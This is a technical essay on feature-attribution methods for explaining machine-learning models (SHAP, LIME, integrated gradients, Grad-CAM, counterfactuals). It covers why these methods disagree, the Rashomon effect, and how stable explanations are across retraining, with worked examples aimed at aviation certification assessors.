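Feature attributions can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

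The alarm has only four versions to fit. If D² is the number of features that are off in a version, each of those features multiplies that version's weight by k = exp(−1/σ²).

| Smoke | Heat | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 | 1 |
| off | on | 2 | k |
| on | off | 1 | k |
| off | off | 0 | k² |

With each version included once and no complexity penalty, a feature's slope is the weighted average score when the feature is on minus the weighted average score when it is off. The slope for smoke is (2 + k)/(1 + k) − 2/(1 + k) = k/(1 + k). The slope for heat is 2 − 1/(1 + k) = 1 + k/(1 + k). Both slopes depend on the width.

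| Width σ | k | Smoke | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.47 |

The attributions approach occlusion's (0, 1) as the neighbourhood narrows and the Shapley values, (0.5, 1.5), as it widens. With three or more features, the wide-neighbourhood limit would generally differ from the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make such a fit return Shapley values for any number of features, and called the method Kernel SHAP. A version with m of the d features on gets the weight (d − 1)/(C(d, m)·m·(d − m)), where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m features from d. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, so the fit must match both of those scores exactly. For the alarm, the two shares must therefore add up to 2. Smoke alone scores 1 and heat alone scores 2, which exceeds that total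 by 1, so the best fit subtracts half a point from each, giving smoke 0.5 and heat 1.5.

An engineer can also sample readings close to the actual ones instead of switching features off. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) calls this variant C-LIME. If the engineer adds bell-curve noise to both readings and fits a line, weighting all samples equally, the slopes are 1 and 2, each multiplied by the share of samples whose sum is below 2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that share is 0.4 per cent and the slopes are almost (0, 0), like the gradients. With a standard deviation of 1 they are (0.09, 0.18), and with 3 they are (0.33, 0.65).

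LIME for tabular data has a similar problem. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), its coefficients are roughly proportional to the gradients, at least if the neighbourhood is not too wide. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that changing the neighbourhood's width can reverse a coefficient's sign, so that a feature that counted for an output now appears to count against it. It recommends a large width to avoid this, but a wide neighbourhood makes the explanation much less local. For the alarm, it gives conditions with no fire nearly as much weight as the fire itself.

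### Five correct answers

| Method | Smoke | Heat | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the score change if this reading changes slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | How far does the score fall if this reading alone drops to zero? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | How much does this reading add, averaged over every order of switching the readings on? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 1.6 | How much does this reading add if both rise from zero in proportion? |
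| LIME, on/off, σ = 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 | What slope best fits the scores with readings on and off, when versions closer to the original count for more? |

The differences all come from the limit of 2. Without it, the score would be x₁ + 2·x₂, and occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME at any width would all give (1, 4). The gradients would be (1, 2), which also become (1, 4) when multiplied by the readings. Han and colleagues show that all five methods fit a linear function to the model and differ in where they fit it and how they measure the error. If the model is already linear, they all recover the same function.

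*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that when two attributions differ, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed. The question becomes well-posed once someone specifies what they want to know. If an engineer wants to know how far the score would fall if the smoke sensor failed and read zero, the answer is zero, and it would be wrong to read the Shapley value of 0.5 as the predicted fall. The Shapley value is a correct average, but it includes a case in which the heat sensor also reads zero.

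The choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients is harder to settle. An investigator could reasonably use either to divide the score of 2 between smoke and heat. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, give a clearer example of the difference, using min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because it is always the smaller of the two, while Shapley values give each feature half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

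An applicant who submits attributions should therefore also state the question and give enough of the settings for someone else to repeat the calculation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions.

### Grad-CAM and counterfactual explanations

*Grad-CAM* (2016) makes a heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces coarse grids showing where the layer responds to different patterns. It weights each grid Aₖ by aₖ, the average gradient of the output with respect to that grid, and combines the grids as max(0, Σ aₖ·Aₖ). It then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In many standard networks, the last grid for a 224-by-224 image is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Such a map might show that a network relied on the area around the runway threshold, but it could hardly explain a two-pixel error in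 a keypoint.

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input instead of a set of shares. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. The changed input is the x* that minimises the distance d(x, x*) while f(x*) has the desired value. For example, a refused borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if they had owed 2,000 euros less. The EU Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that an explanation close to this might be enough.

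For the alarm, one counterfactual is that the score would have been below 2 if heat had been just under 0.5. This gives the distance to the point where the score starts to move, which the gradients did not show. The nearest counterfactual depends on how the engineer measures distance. Lowering heat alone is the smallest change if distance means the total change in the two readings, but with straight-line distance the nearest point is about (0.4, 0.8), where both readings are lower.

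### Methods in common use

SHAP is the most popular method for tabular data, and Grad-CAM is the most popular for medical images. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 22 studies that used explanation methods, 21 with SHAP and one with LIME. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reviewed 56 papers that used explanations for scientific discovery and counted 39 with SHAP. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 of 32 studies used Grad-CAM or a related method, and only two used SHAP. *Explainable AI in healthcare* covered 36 studies of several kinds and found about 21 with SHAP, 12 with Grad-CAM and 11 with LIME, with many studies using more than one method.

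*XAI-Arena* (2026) also lists DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, and two global methods among the common tools. Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes with one feature. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling a feature's values among the cases reduces the model's accuracy.

Inherently interpretable models are much rarer than post-hoc methods, at least in cancer imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that 82.2 per cent used only post-hoc methods, while 5.7 per cent used only inherently interpretable ones.

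These figures come from research papers, most of them medical, so they are a poor guide to what aviation applicants submit. They are also weak evidence of the methods' quality. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* attributes the repeated use of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM in healthcare research to popularity rather than systematic comparison. An applicant who chooses a method by popularity could submit Shapley values when the need recorded under EXP-02 was to know what happens if a sensor fails.

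## Finding out why the methods disagree

An applicant who picks SHAP because it is popular may never learn that another method would have ranked the same features differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often practitioners notice such conflicts, how large the conflicts are, and how people choose between the explanations.

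Krishna and colleagues' best-known figure is that 84 per cent of practitioners run into disagreement. It comes from interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers recruited them by emailing the explainable machine-learning groups of three American technology and finance companies, and all 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. The figure therefore describes specialists, 22 of whom almost always ran more than one method, which is necessary to see a disagreement. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) nevertheless attributes the 84 per cent to a "large practitioner study". In a second, partly overlapping group, 14 of 19 people said they saw disagreements in their work, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention.

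### Six measures of agreement

Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the methods' raw numbers, since a LIME slope and a Shapley value are different kinds of quantity. Instead, they checked whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these checks into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refused loan, and an engineer ranks the features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign.

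| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt, −30 | Debt, −0.9 |
| 2 | Income, +12 | Years in job, −0.4 |
| 3 | Years in job, +8 | Income, +0.3 |
| 4 | Postcode, −2 | Postcode, −0.1 |

The first four measures below use only the top k features (k is three here) and report the result as a fraction of k. The last two use every feature, or any set the engineer chooses.

| Measure | What it records | Result |
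|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in both lists with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n the number of features | 0.8 |
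| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

These two explanations agree perfectly on one measure and only by a third on another. The result also depends on the choice of k. With seven features and a k of five, two random lists share 71 per cent of their features on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

### What the comparison found

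Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient × input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They applied these methods to models for two tabular datasets, one of 1,000 German loan applicants and one of 4,937 defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend. They also tested a network that sorts news by topic and one that recognises objects in photographs.

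For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For the news network, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Versions of the measures that give partial credit for nearby ranks showed somewhat less disagreement.

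On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but agreement between these two groups was poor. This suggests that some of the disagreement arose because the groups measure different quantities. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes with a feature, while gradient × input is the feature's contribution to the score. For the score x₁ + 2·x₂ at the input (10, 1), the gradients are (1, 2) and the contributions are (10, 2). The two methods therefore rank the features in opposite orders, though each ranking is correct for the quantity it measures.

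### How people chose between conflicting explanations

The second study had 25 participants, about half of them from universities. The researchers showed each participant five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network, selected for strong disagreement, and asked which explanation they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0 per cent. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases.

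Of the reasons participants gave for their choices, 33 per cent were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent, 32 per cent that an explanation fitted the participant's intuition, and 23 per cent that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these involves checking the explanation against the model, and choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations. One participant did find an unwelcome explanation useful. Gradient × input had given weight only to age and race, which the participant took as a possible sign of biased data.

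Fourteen people described how they resolve disagreements between methods in their own work. Seven relied on rules of thumb, five had no clear way of doing it, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper combines the first two groups, 12 people in total, when it states that 86 per cent use ad hoc heuristics or are uncertain.

### Causes within one fixed model

Explanations can change when someone retrains a model, but methods also disagree about a model that stays exactly the same.

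Two attribution methods can disagree simply because they use different baselines. In the linear model f = 3·x₁ + 2·x₂, each input's attribution is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. At the input (1, 2), a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 3·1 = 3 and 2·2 = 4, so x₂ ranks first. Changing the baseline to (0, 1) reduces the attribution of x₂ to 2·1 = 2, and x₁ ranks first. Because the model is linear, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the same attributions for a given baseline. An engineer who ran all three with one baseline would therefore see them agree, with no sign that the ranking depended on the baseline.

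The baseline's effect is less obvious in images. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assign a completely black pixel an attribution of zero, however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider a blurred or average image a more suitable baseline. A blurred baseline can still understate the importance of smooth areas, because blurring hardly changes them.

When features are correlated, removing one can mean different things. Let f = x₁, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁. Both are 1 in the case to be explained, and both average 0 over all cases. Interventional Shapley values replace a removed feature with its values from other cases, regardless of the remaining features. Conditional Shapley values use only replacements that are consistent with the remaining features.

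| Features kept | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The scores differ only when x₂ alone is kept. The interventional calculation then sets x₁ to its average of 0, while the conditional one sets it to 1, because x₁ must be 1 when x₂ = 1. Averaging each feature's credit over the two possible orders gives interventional values of (1, 0) and conditional values of (0.5, 0.5).

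The difference could matter for safety. Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters whose readings always match, and a network receives both but uses only the first. The interventional values correctly show that the network depends entirely on that altimeter. The conditional values correctly reflect that either reading is enough to predict the output, but they could lead an assessor to believe that the second altimeter is a working backup. The drawback of interventional values is that they require running the model on input combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. Both versions are common, according to *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, so an assessor can't tell from the name "SHAP" in a certification file which one the applicant used.

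Methods can also disagree when features are independent, if the effect of one depends on another. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a model containing the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For an input where both are 1, the term is 3. Adding x₁ when no features are included has no effect on average, because the two possible values of x₂ cancel out. Removing x₁ when both features are included lowers the score by 3. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two effects, 1.5.

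Finally, methods that fit a line to the model depend on the size of the neighbourhood, as the fire alarm's LIME slopes did.

### What theory rules out

Han and colleagues proved that no neighbourhood gives an explanation that works everywhere, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let g be the simple function, usually linear, that a method fits to the model f around one input. Each simple function of that type has a worst error over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these worst errors. However well g fits f in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its worst error is at least d. This is because g is one of the simple functions, so its error must reach at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

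For example, suppose an alarm with one sensor has the score min(x, 2), where x is a reading from 0 to 4. The best straight line is 0.5·x + 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at readings of 0, 2 and 4, so d is 0.5. An explanation based on the gradient at x = 3 is a flat line at 2, which is exact for every reading above 2 but wrong by 2 at a reading of 0.

The theorem assumes little beyond an error measure that is zero only when g matches f. It is trivial when the model is already of the simple type, because d is then zero. It also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters in practice. An applicant can choose a neighbourhood that fits the stated need and stays within the operational design domain. Han and colleagues point out that the best explanation is then the one fitted there. Their framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM.

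Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, reached a more damaging result for SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most respected methods. Both are complete (their attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline) and linear. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour.

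A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at the input, x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1, whatever the model does at other values. The model could be f = x, which is rising at x = 1, or it could be 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x beyond that, which is falling at x = 1. Both models give a refused borrower the same attribution, so any rule that uses it to predict whether a slightly higher x would raise the score must be wrong about one of them. With several features, completeness alone no longer determines each feature's attribution, so the proof also uses linearity.

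This result is a worst case over a whole class of models, for someone who has only the attributions. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads on any particular model, or that SHAP fails at its intended purpose of dividing up a score. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. In the example, the gradients are 1 and −2, which answer the borrower's question correctly. Running the models at x = 1.1 also answers it correctly, with scores of 1.1 and 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of approach, where you define the task and then query the model repeatedly.

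In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the output alone does. They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable. For example, a function with a slope of 1 at one input can turn downwards almost immediately. They also prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

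The same methods become informative when someone can limit how complicated the model is. If the score's slope is 1 and cannot change by more than 2 per unit of x, the slope stays at or above 0.8 for the next 0.1, so the score must rise over that distance. An applicant could strengthen a gradient explanation by proving such a limit for the model. Günther and colleagues' proofs concern tabular data and don't cover runway images.

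### Checking whether two explanations really conflict

Sarpong and Commey have a good reply to the more alarming readings of Krishna and colleagues' results. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a rule for removing features, a path from baseline to input and a way of generating altered inputs. Otherwise it reflects the engineer's choices. They propose four steps for investigating a conflict:

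1. Check that both methods explain the same number, such as a probability or the raw score behind it, and the same features, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare the baselines and the rules for removing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a much longer calculation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps turn up no difference that matters.

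Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured would end at step two, including any between plain gradients and Kernel SHAP. Step three would probably remove few conflicts, because the researchers had already increased their sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much.

The steps leave out one of Sarpong and Commey's own conditions, the path between baseline and input. For the fire alarm, Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5) and integrated gradients are (0.4, 1.6). Both explain the same score with the same baseline and no approximation error, so an assessor would reach step four and treat the difference as a substantive disagreement, even though it comes entirely from the path. An assessor should therefore add the path to step two. Two exact methods that match in every respect will then usually be the same method, and any remaining conflict is more likely to come from a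 software error than from the model.

The protocol thus explains a great deal of the disagreement, but it doesn't determine which quantity the applicant should submit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the criteria for faithfulness also define different quantities, so the applicant can't automatically settle the choice with a faithfulness score. The paper argues that an explanation's purpose has to determine what the explanation claims.

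### Splitting the input space

Herbinger and colleagues try to make methods agree by explaining the model separately in different regions. In their example with 3·x₁·x₂, they split the cases by the value of x₂. Where x₂ is 1, the term is 3·x₁, and adding x₁, removing it and computing its Shapley value all give the same answer. Splitting can also reduce correlation between features, since two that move together across the whole dataset may be nearly independent within a region.

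Their method, GRANITE, finds the regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries a range of splits, calculates how much two chosen explanations would differ on each side, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It stops when it reaches a set depth or the regions become too small.

They tested it on hourly bicycle hires in Washington. The explanations had disagreed about the effect of the time of day, because hires peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Separating the two kinds of day removed much of the disagreement. Across four pairs of explanations and three types of model, one split left 21 to 42 per cent of the original disagreement on test data. Three levels of splits, which allow up to eight regions, left 2 to 16 per cent.

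The reduction is large, but these figures come from a single dataset, and each concerns either interactions or correlation, not both. They also compare only methods that mask features, so they don't show what would happen to the gradient methods in Krishna and colleagues' study. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose effects change smoothly may need many regions. Even the fire alarm would be awkward to divide into regions, because its scores level off along the slanted line x₁ + 2·x₂ = 2 and the tree splits on one feature at a time. A runway network would be much harder, since a split on the brightness of one pixel would mean very little.

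The methods also agree because the question has changed. Within the region where x₂ is 1, x₂ never varies, so it gets no credit. Its influence appears only in the definition of the region, and an assessor who read the attributions without that definition would conclude that x₂ didn't matter.

### Why averaging doesn't settle the matter

Averaging an applicant's conflicting explanations doesn't work when they come from methods that measure different things. In the example with the copied feature, the average of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.75, 0.25), which is wrong both about what the model uses and about which readings are enough to predict its output. Averaging does make sense for repeated runs of one sampling method, because their random errors tend to cancel out.

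The average also depends on which methods are included. Including both plain gradients and SmoothGrad counts nearly the same explanation twice. Even when the methods agree, they can all mislead in the same way. Suppose one sensor measures the heat of a fire plus the temperature of the room, another measures only the room, and a model subtracts the second reading from the first. Room temperature has no statistical connection with fire, but the model needs it to correct the first reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to features of this kind. The model does use the second sensor, but an investigator who concluded that warm rooms were a sign of fire would be mistaken, and averaging these methods would not correct the mistake.

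In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) instead present software that displays SHAP, LIME and rules from the model side by side, so that specialists can look for contradictions and resolve them with their knowledge of the field. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. This is a sensible way to find outputs that need investigation, but expert knowledge can't establish which explanation is faithful.

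## Checking whether an explanation survives retraining and small changes

An applicant can resolve most conflicts between methods by committing to one method, one baseline and one rule for removing features. The explanations can still change when someone retrains the model, because many models can have nearly equal accuracy yet reach their outputs in different ways, which is known as model multiplicity.

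The aircraft in the earlier example has two altimeters, A and B, which gave identical readings on every flight in the training data. A developer trains a model to estimate the aircraft's height for the gear horn, which should sound below 500 feet. Because A and B are always equal in these data, the model w·A + (1 − w)·B fits equally well for any value of w. Three training runs might give w = 1, w = 0 and w = 0.5. The table gives each model's attributions at 400 feet (interventional Shapley values with a baseline of zero) and its behaviour at the same height if altimeter A has stuck at 2,000 feet.

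| Model | Attribution to A | Attribution to B | Estimate with A stuck | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | 2,000 | Silent |
| B | 0 | 400 | 400 | Sounds |
| (A + B)/2 | 200 | 200 | 1,200 | Silent |

All three models get the same score on any test set recorded with working altimeters. The first two have opposite explanations, and an assessor can use these to tell correctly which model will fail if altimeter A does. The test score doesn't show this, although a test with a deliberately stuck altimeter would show it more directly. Conditional Shapley values would again hide the difference, because they are 200 for each altimeter in all three models. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) nevertheless recommends them for scientific discovery, where the aim is to find out which variables matter in the world.

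### The Rashomon effect

Breiman (2001) described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* and named it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. In one example, a statistician wants to predict an outcome from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the equations usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman gave three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, each time from new random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

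Later researchers defined the Rashomon set as every model whose loss is at most ε above the best model's, where ε is a tolerance the engineer chooses. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici also proposed a measure of how much a feature's importance varies across a class of models. For the horn, a model's reliance on altimeter A can range from zero to total.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) treat the effect as mostly good news. The horn example shows how it can help. The model min(A, B) fits the training data as well as the other three, and it sounds the horn if either altimeter reads below 500 feet. It would still work if A stuck at 2,000, though it would give false alarms if either altimeter stuck at a low reading. The developer can have this protection without losing any accuracy.

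*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on the same data. This is a serious objection for a scientist who wants to use the model to learn about the world. It matters less to a certifier, who has to approve one particular set of weights, as long as the explanation describes those weights.

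Something close to the altimeter example happens with real networks. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks from different starting weights to copy an expert's actions in a simulated environment. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state the system can reach, to find networks that behaved identically. Some of these networks ranked the input features differently. When the researchers changed the environment, combinations of such networks were more robust than individual ones, which suggests that the hidden differences affected behaviour there.

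### Equal predictions from different kinds of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tests whether models that make the same prediction also have the same explanation. The study trained five models on each of 24 tabular datasets. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The study kept only the test cases that all five models classified alike, 68.3 per cent on average, and compared the models' SHAP rankings for each case.

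The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost's explanation and age in logistic regression's.

The study treated predictions as equal if they gave the same yes-or-no answer, so a risk of 51 per cent could match a risk of 99 per cent, although SHAP would be dividing up very different scores. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression. These can differ in how they remove features, so some of the gap may come from the explanation methods. When the study used LIME for all the models on five datasets, tree models still agreed more with each other than with logistic regression, but the gap was only 0.08,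 compared with 0.26 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's straight-line fits, which make different models look more alike.

Thackshanaramana concludes that explanations disagree because of the kind of model, not random variation in training. The main evidence is an experiment that used the same training and test data throughout. Retraining XGBoost with a new random seed produced explanations that had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with the originals, while the correlation between XGBoost's explanations and logistic regression's was 0.369. But XGBoost's documentation shows that it uses all the rows and columns of the data for every tree by default, so changing the seed has almost no effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that 50 XGBoost models trained this way had identical rankings. Thackshanaramana used the default settings,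 so the experiment almost certainly compared a model with copies of itself. A short code example in Caraker and colleagues' paper has the same flaw and would train 25 identical models.

Neural networks do start from random weights. Thackshanaramana found a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of pairs of networks, compared with 10.0 per cent of pairs of tree models, and acknowledges that this complicates the paper's conclusion. The 34.4 per cent figure is probably the most relevant in the study for the makers of a runway network, though it comes from tabular data.

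Thackshanaramana also argues mathematically that more data won't close the gap between trees and linear models when the effect of one feature depends on another, because a linear model can't represent that dependence. This is a good argument, but it describes a real difference between the models, which a faithful explanation should show.

### Stability depends on the method too

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a model's explanations should not be called stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared the heat maps before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts more of the network's layers. To exclude changes caused by correcting mistakes, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks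 classified correctly at both stages.

Researchers measured the stability of two methods related to Grad-CAM by comparing pairs of heat maps. They divided the area that both maps highlighted by the area that at least one of them highlighted, so a score of 1 means that the highlighted area did not change.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
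| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. The paper calls this a complete reversal, which is an exaggeration, since ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. But an applicant with InceptionV3 could make its explanations look more stable by reporting only the LayerCAM score. Elangovan and Ting want regulators to have manufacturers specify the method in their submissions and validate the explanations again if they change it. That seems a reasonable demand, and it takes little effort to meet.

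Their scores can't show which network has the better explanations. Fine-tuning changed the weights of all three, so a heat map that moved may have correctly reflected a change in the network.

### Measuring stability

An engineer can measure stability in three ways, and each isolates a different source of change.

An engineer can check for sampling error by rerunning the explanation software on the same model and input. Caraker and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network, drawing a new sample of 50 background cases each time. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped in more than 10 per cent of runs. Of the 435 pairs, 11 per cent were unstable, and with 200 background cases only 4 per cent were. When they trained 20 networks instead, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable, so sampling error could explain only a small part of the instability.

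**Retraining.** Here the engineer changes the random seed or the sample of training data. Suppose five retrained credit models give debt more importance than income by 4, −1, 3, −2 and 1 points. Two of the five put income first, so the flip rate is 40 per cent. Caraker and colleagues also calculate

Z = |mean difference|/(standard deviation/√M)

where M is the number of models. The mean here is 1 and the standard deviation 2.55, so Z is 0.88. They treat a ranking as unreliable if Z is below 1.96, which is sensible, but they also claim that above this threshold the flip rate is at most about 2.5 per cent. Their own formula doesn't support that. For five models with a Z of 1.96 it gives a flip rate of 19 per cent, so applicants should report the flip rate itself.

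Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 52 of the datasets, or 68 per cent. They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2 per cent would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 retrained models. Under Regulation B, a lender using any one of these models would be right to give the reason that model produced.

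**Small input changes.** The engineer alters the input slightly, keeps only the altered versions x′ that leave the output (almost) unchanged, and finds the largest value of

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖/‖x′ − x‖

where E is the explanation. A large value means that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. For images, the engineer might add faint noise to a runway photograph, confirm that the keypoints stay where they were, and compare the heat maps.

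### Finding out whether the model changed

If rerunning the software on the same model and input changes the explanation, the problem is with the explanation. The usual remedy is a larger sample. The results of the other two tests need more interpretation.

An explanation can correctly change a lot when the output barely changes, as the fire alarm with the score min(x₁ + 2·x₂, 2) shows. With smoke at 1 and heat at 0.49, the score is 1.98 and the gradients are (1, 2). If heat rises to 0.51, the score reaches its limit of 2 and the gradients become (0, 0). The gradients are correct both times, because a little more smoke would raise the first score but not the second. Integrated gradients hardly change, from (1, 0.98) to (0.99, 1.01), because they average over the whole path from the baseline. For the same reason, they don't show that the alarm has stopped responding to small changes.

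After retraining, an engineer can test whether the original and retrained models behave as their explanations imply. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) make this check systematic in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one on house prices and one on wine quality, and kept those with errors within 15 per cent of the lowest. If the explanations ranked different features first for two models, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was to that feature. With SHAP, 76 per cent of such pairs failed this test on the housing data and 66 per cent on the wine data, close to the result for random attributions.

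Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of these differences are artefacts of the explanations. They may be right, but their test shifts one feature by a fixed amount, which isn't what a SHAP value measures, so a correct SHAP value could fail it. The top features also differed in only 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons. With LIME, all 27 wine models had the same top feature in almost every case. Either that feature dominates or LIME misses differences between the models, and the study doesn't show which.

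A separate problem is that developers can deliberately build models that produce misleading post-hoc explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this practice adversarial fairwashing.

Caraker and colleagues prove that some instability is unavoidable. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to every model, identical for all of them, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The altimeter example contains nearly the whole proof, because a faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for another, so no single ranking can be right for both. They recommend averaging SHAP importances across 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is uncertain. For the models that use one altimeter each, the result would be a tie between A and B.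 The tie fairly describes what training tends to produce, but it is wrong about whichever of the two models the aircraft carries.

### Approving a retrained model

Explanations can drift far over repeated updates. Caraker and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of retraining on synthetic data with strongly correlated features, adding 5 per cent noise each time. The rank correlation started at 1, fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. Explanations of real models may drift much less. On 32,581 real loans, the same researchers found no unstable pairs among the correlated features they tested, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. An applicant therefore has to measure the drift for its own model.

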